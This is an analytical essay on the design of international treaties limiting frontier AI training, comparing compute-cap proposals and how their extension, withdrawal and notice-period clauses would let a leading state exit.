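The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for discussing AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the announcement did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

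The report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in Taiwan's United Daily News gave the 27th as the date of the November round. It is unclear whether that round took place, and neither government appears to have announced a result.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Trump had previously declared that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but he told Fox News that both leaders wanted reasonable AI rules, according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's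 Xi want moderate AI rules*.

These arrangements don't limit either country's AI development. The dialogue may also depend on the trade talks in which it is held, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

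### Finke's five-year agreement

Finke assumes an agreement between China and the members of NATO that caps the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. The parties would raise the cap in steps as the risks fell. He calls the test for each step a relaxation condition.

Finke doubts that negotiators could write good conditions at the start. His precedent is the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, in which governments committed to research and left binding limits for later. AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned, so he reverses the order, applying the limits from the first day and leaving the parties to settle later how to lift them.

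During the five-year term, the parties would set up an organisation to propose the conditions, which would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties themselves would decide whether to accept them. If they could not agree by the end of year five, they "may agree to extend the agreement by another 2 years, or terminate it".

Finke does not say what happens if the parties agree on neither the conditions nor the extension. Since he writes that the agreement should end after five years, it would apparently lapse. Any party could then end it by rejecting both. With NATO's 32 members and China, 33 states would have this veto, and the leading state would probably have the most reason to use it. The agreement could also lapse by accident. If each state had to ratify the extension and had the 5 per cent chance of missing the deadline assumed in earlier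 examples, the chance of at least one missing it would be 82 per cent.

The veto also gives the leading state influence over the conditions. If the organisation proposes strict conditions, the leading state can reject them and offer to accept looser ones. The other parties must then choose between that offer and no limits at all. Oregon's voters faced a similar choice when the fallback was a school budget of zero. Finke wants the parties to decide so that the conditions are neither too lax nor too strict, but a default of no limits favours lax ones.

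The parties could easily disagree at year five. Finke considers several conditions and recommends none of them as sufficient. One would require a capable AI system that produces no harmful output when paid testers attack it. In an open challenge he cites, several testers defeated a system on all ten test cases within five days. He also expects that American and Chinese experts, if surveyed now, would give many contradictory answers about the risks and how best to address them, although he thinks their views will converge as the risks become clearer.

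If unanimity seems too hard to reach, Finke suggests letting a designated subset of the parties move the agreement to its next phase. He does not name the states. If the subset were the United States and China, 31 other parties would lose their vetoes, but the leading state would keep its own. A subset without the United States could approve conditions over its objection, but the United States would probably have little reason to sign such a text. Finke's suggestion covers only the move to the next phase, so a two-year extension would still seem to need everyone's consent.

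Another of Finke's possible conditions has the opposite effect. The parties might lift the limits only after creating a joint global AI project. If the project had to include a particular state, he notes, that state would have considerable influence over whether the agreement stayed in force. China, for example, could prolong the limits on American companies by declining to join.

### Preparing for the end date

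Finke warns that developers confident that the parties will not renew the agreement can use the time before expiry to prepare for a larger effort. His cap applies to training runs, not to chips, buildings or power supplies, so the law would allow much of this preparation. The fastest planned construction time he cites for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months. A company that started building one at the end of year four could begin a training run far above the cap on the day the agreement ended.

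The parties could restrict such preparations too, but Finke expects this to make enforcement harder. A data centre that runs existing AI systems for millions of customers can also train new ones, so inspectors could not tell from the building what its owner planned to do after the agreement expired. He adds that outside interests can concentrate their efforts to influence the renewal decision around a known end date.

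Preparing for a lapse also makes renewal less attractive. In the five-state example, continuation leaves the leading state 2 worse off and the others 9 better off in total, for a joint gain of 7. Suppose each state expects a lapse and builds data centres that will stand partly idle if the cap continues. If this makes a lapse worth 1 more to each state, the joint gain from renewal falls to 2. If it makes a lapse worth 1.5 more to each, renewal leaves the group 0.5 worse off, and no payment between the states can save the agreement. The agreement would then lapse because the states expected it to, even though all five could have gained from renewal before they started building.

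If the agreement continues by default, developers have no common date to prepare for. A leading state that plans to withdraw can still prepare in secret or in ways the text allows, but the other parties have less reason to do the same.

### An agreement with no end date

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a much stricter agreement. It would hold back the development of artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until the critical safety problems were solved. This could take decades.

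The agreement would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Several models already exceed this limit, including DeepSeek-R1, at about four times the limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Because better algorithms could produce dangerous systems within these limits, the agreement would also restrict some AI research.

The parties would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. A company could still accumulate chips before leaving, but the other parties would have a good chance of noticing.

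The draft appears to have unlimited duration and to let a party withdraw on 12 months' notice. During the notice period, the departing state would have to help inspectors certify that it could not build dangerous AI systems after it left. The other parties could take protective action against a state that remained a danger. The means of enforcement that Scher and colleagues list include sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disrupting a superintelligence project.

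A state that left New START could build the weapons the treaty had limited. Here, the certification requirement would let a state leave the organisation lawfully only after it had given up the means to do what the agreement prohibited. That kind of exit might suit a government that disliked the inspections or the expense, but it would be no use to a leading state that wanted to build superintelligence. Such a state would probably give notice and refuse certification, and the other parties would have to decide whether to stop it.

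The other members might be unable to stop the United States from leaving. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. If the council could act only with both members' consent, the United States could block action against itself, much as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can. If China could act alone, it would have to consider cutting off or sabotaging the data centres of a country with nuclear weapons. That threat might deter a small state from leaving, but an American government could reasonably doubt that China would carry it out.

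Whether the United States would sign in the first place depends on how dangerous it thinks superintelligence is. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. But they estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. A government that believed there was a 10 per cent chance of human extinction, the figure they use to make their case, might think a six-month lead a small loss. Trump seems far from this view. VOA quotes him calling the technology "almost completely good".

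A government that believed this would also have little wish to leave, so the exit clause would matter mainly if that government changed its mind or lost office to people who disagreed. Scher and colleagues envisage limits lasting for decades, which would span many American presidential terms.

Finke cites several other proposals to limit frontier AI, including one by Scholefield and colleagues (2025), but finds that how to weaken or end such an agreement has received little attention. He also cites a 2023 argument by the physicist Anthony Aguirre that humanity should never develop AI above certain levels, which would imply an agreement with no provision for ending it.

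### A leading state that wants out in year four

Suppose several states have agreed to limit AI for an initial term of five years. Halfway through the fourth year, after an election, the leading state wants to leave. The table shows its position under different rules, first without an emergency exit and then with one that takes four months. The state has no other right to withdraw, except where the table gives a notice period.

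| Rule | What it must do | Earliest lawful exit | What the others keep | Effect of a four-month emergency exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual consent | Refuse an extension | 5 years | Nothing | 14 months sooner; the others keep the treaty and can extend it themselves |
| Majority vote on a two-year extension | Win the vote, or wait if it loses | 5 years if it wins, 7 if it loses | If it loses, the treaty with the leading state in it | 14 or 38 months sooner; the others keep the treaty without it |
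| Tacit renewal for five years, 12 months' notice | Give notice within six months | 5 years, or 10 if it is late | The treaty without the leading state | 14 months sooner; the deadline no longer matters |
| Open-ended continuation, two years' notice | Give notice now | 5½ years | The treaty without it, and two years' warning | 20 months sooner; only four months' warning |
| No end date, 12 months' notice and certification | Give notice and prove it cannot build dangerous systems | 4½ years | The treaty, and some assurance about the leading state | 8 months sooner; much less time for certification |
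| Review conference from year five, on Antarctic terms | Win approval for an amendment that then fails | 10 years, if the conference takes a year | The treaty without the leading state | More than six years sooner |
| Termination only with rivals' consent | Obtain that consent | None without it | The whole treaty | It can leave after all; the others keep the treaty without it |

With the emergency exit, the earliest departure under every rule is three years and ten months after the agreement began. The leading state must announce that extraordinary events have occurred, but if it alone judges whether they have, the extension rule hardly affects how soon it can leave. Finke's proposal combines the emergency exit with the mutual-consent rule in the first row, so the leading state can either leave within four months or say nothing and wait for year five.

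The other parties might prefer the leading state to use the emergency exit, because the agreement would then continue among them and they could extend it without that state's consent.

For the same reason, a leading state that wants to race ahead alone might withdraw early, since its rivals would remain bound until they left too. They could prevent this by citing its notice as an extraordinary event and giving their own. If China gave notice in the same week as the United States, both would be free within days, but if it waited until the Americans had left, it would be bound for another four months, and it might already have been seven months behind. A short notice period therefore pushes rivals to give notice before they have had time to persuade the leading state to stay.

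If the United States and China were the only parties to the treaty, a US withdrawal would leave China with no agreement, whichever rule allowed it. The fourth column matters only if the remaining members would still gain from limiting one another.

### Notice periods and the pace of AI

Researchers often measure AI progress by task horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would take. The UK AI Security Institute (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, 2026) and Anthropic (*When AI builds itself*, 2026) both found that horizons double roughly every four months. If that continued, the horizon would grow eightfold during a 12-month notice period. The last column of the table shows the effect of a doubling every eight months instead.

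| Notice period | Found in | Growth if horizons double every four months | Growth if they double every eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | New START, NPT | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 months | Finke's proposal | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | INF Treaty | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 months | North Atlantic Treaty | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| 24 months | Washington Naval Treaty | 64 times | 8 times |

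These figures are for AI development without a treaty. A departing state would still have to obey the limits during its notice period, so its systems should improve more slowly. Under Finke's cap, better data and algorithms might still improve them without more computing power. Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research into such improvements, so systems should improve even less during the notice period under their agreement.

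Measurements of the strongest systems are also uncertain. METR, the research organisation with the best-known estimates, warns that its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours, and a leading model had already reached at least that level in spring 2026. A doubling time based on past models may therefore be a poor guide to what happens four years into an agreement.

The time it takes to build a data centre is probably a better basis for choosing a notice period. Finke's four months match the record for building one, but he chose that period with a state outside the agreement in mind. When a member leaves, the others have to match its preparations. With four months' notice, they could do so only by building at record speed, and the leaving state might have started building long before it gave notice. Twelve months would let them complete a gigawatt-scale data centre at the fastest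 planned pace.

The same 12 months could be dangerous if the threat came from outside. Finke acknowledges that his four-month figure assumes the members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's growth in computing power. If the members tracked chips from the factory, as Scher and colleagues propose, they should see that growth earlier and could accept a longer notice period. Scher and colleagues also think the next closest developer after the United States and China would need a couple of years to catch up, although they stress that the pace of progress is uncertain.

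Drafters could set two notice periods to deal with this. A member could leave on four months' notice if a technical body confirmed that an outsider was building a facility capable of exceeding the cap, and on 12 or 24 months' notice for any other reason. The short exit would serve Finke's purpose, but a leading state that had simply changed its policy could not use it. However, governments have usually insisted on judging emergencies for themselves, and the leading state might not let an international body decide when it could respond to a threat.

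### Closing several exits at once

A leading state that wants to escape an AI agreement's limits will use the easiest way out, so a strict extension rule needs other provisions to support it. Suppose the agreement continues by default and ends only if the leading state's main rivals consent. The leading state then cannot end the limits for everyone by letting a deadline pass. But if it can withdraw alone, it can free itself from the limits without making concessions to win its rivals' consent.

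A long notice period for withdrawal gives the rivals time to prepare, but only if they can trust that the departing state is obeying the limits in the meantime, which is hard to establish without inspections. The INF Treaty's six-month notice period gave neither side much protection once both had suspended their obligations. An AI agreement could state that no party may suspend inspections during the notice period, even in response to a breach. A government could still shut out the inspectors, but the others would know at once that it was in breach.

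A survival clause could also keep inspections going for a year or two after withdrawal. The departing state would have little reason to admit inspectors unless it lost something by refusing, so the other parties could make its supply of chips depend on letting them in. The United States designs most of the leading AI chips, but it relies heavily on factories in Taiwan to make them and on a Dutch company for the most advanced manufacturing equipment. Scher and colleagues include export controls on chips and manufacturing inputs. Cutting off supply would work slowly, because a state that left could keep using the chips it already had.

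Control over existing chips would work faster. The parties could house part of the leading state's computing power on one another's territory, or build chips that run only with digital keys from several governments. Finke describes proposals in which the parties hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. He does not assume such a system will exist, and without one he expects a departing great power to face only minor material losses, so its main reason to comply would be its reputation.

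The number of governments needed to stop the chips matters. In the five-state example, the leading state gains 2 if the treaty ends, while B, C, D and E lose 3, 3, 2 and 1. Suppose it announces that it will ignore the limits, and each of the other four holds a key:

| Key-holders needed to stop the chips | States the leading state must win over | Cheapest payment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
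| Any one | All four | 9 | One state can stop the chips in an unrelated dispute |
| Two | Three | 6 | Two states can do so together |
| Three | Two | 3 | Three states can do so together |
| All four | One | 1 | The leading state can buy E's refusal and still gain |

If any one of the four key-holders can stop the chips, each can threaten the leading state's economy in a dispute over tariffs or anything else. If all four must act together, the leading state can prevent a stop by winning over the least committed one. Requiring two or three to act avoids both problems in this example. With real governments the figures would be uncertain, and a leading state with close allies among the key-holders might not have to offer them anything.

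The greater difficulty is technical. Scher and colleagues expect that the parties will have to develop tamper-resistant controls for AI chips, and would rely at first on inspectors with continuous physical access. A government that holds the chips and has its own chip designers might eventually defeat a digital lock. Keeping the chips in another country makes this less likely, but the host could seize them or use them itself, and the leading state would have to accept that risk for one of its most valuable assets.

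### Would a leading state accept being bound?

Each of these provisions makes leaving harder, which gives a leading state another reason not to join. Finke expects governments to want a plausible way out because their views of AI's risks and benefits are likely to change faster than their views in other policy areas. He also thinks states are more likely to break an agreement that restricts their sovereignty too much, especially if the other parties cannot stop a violator's chips.

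A simple calculation shows which restrictions are likely to discourage the leading state most. Suppose the state gains 1 a year from an agreement for the first three years because it fears an uncontrolled race. It then learns more about the technology, and is equally likely to keep gaining 1 a year or to start losing 2 a year. It values future years as much as the present.

If the agreement lasts 20 years with no exit, the state expects to gain a total of 3 in the first three years and lose an average of 0.5 a year over the next 17. Its total is −5.5, so it does not join. If it can give notice as soon as it learns that it is losing, it bears losses only during the notice period. Its total is then 9.5 with two years' notice and 11.2 with four months'. The longer notice reduces the value of joining by about 15 per cent and gives the other parties 20 more months to prepare.

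On these numbers, negotiators could ask the leading state for much more notice and it would still join, but it would not accept a long period with no exit. This result depends on how much the state might lose by waiting. If it thought it could lose a decisive military advantage, worth 20 a year, through restraint, two years' notice would reduce its total to −8.5 and it would stay out. With four months' notice, its total would be about 8.2 and it would join.

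A state that is already ahead will probably negotiate with that second possibility in mind. One that is behind has more reason to accept a strict exit rule, since it expects the rule to constrain another state. China might therefore now favour a long notice period and a veto for rivals over termination. But a government that hoped to overtake the United States within a few years would have to consider that the same clauses could soon constrain it.
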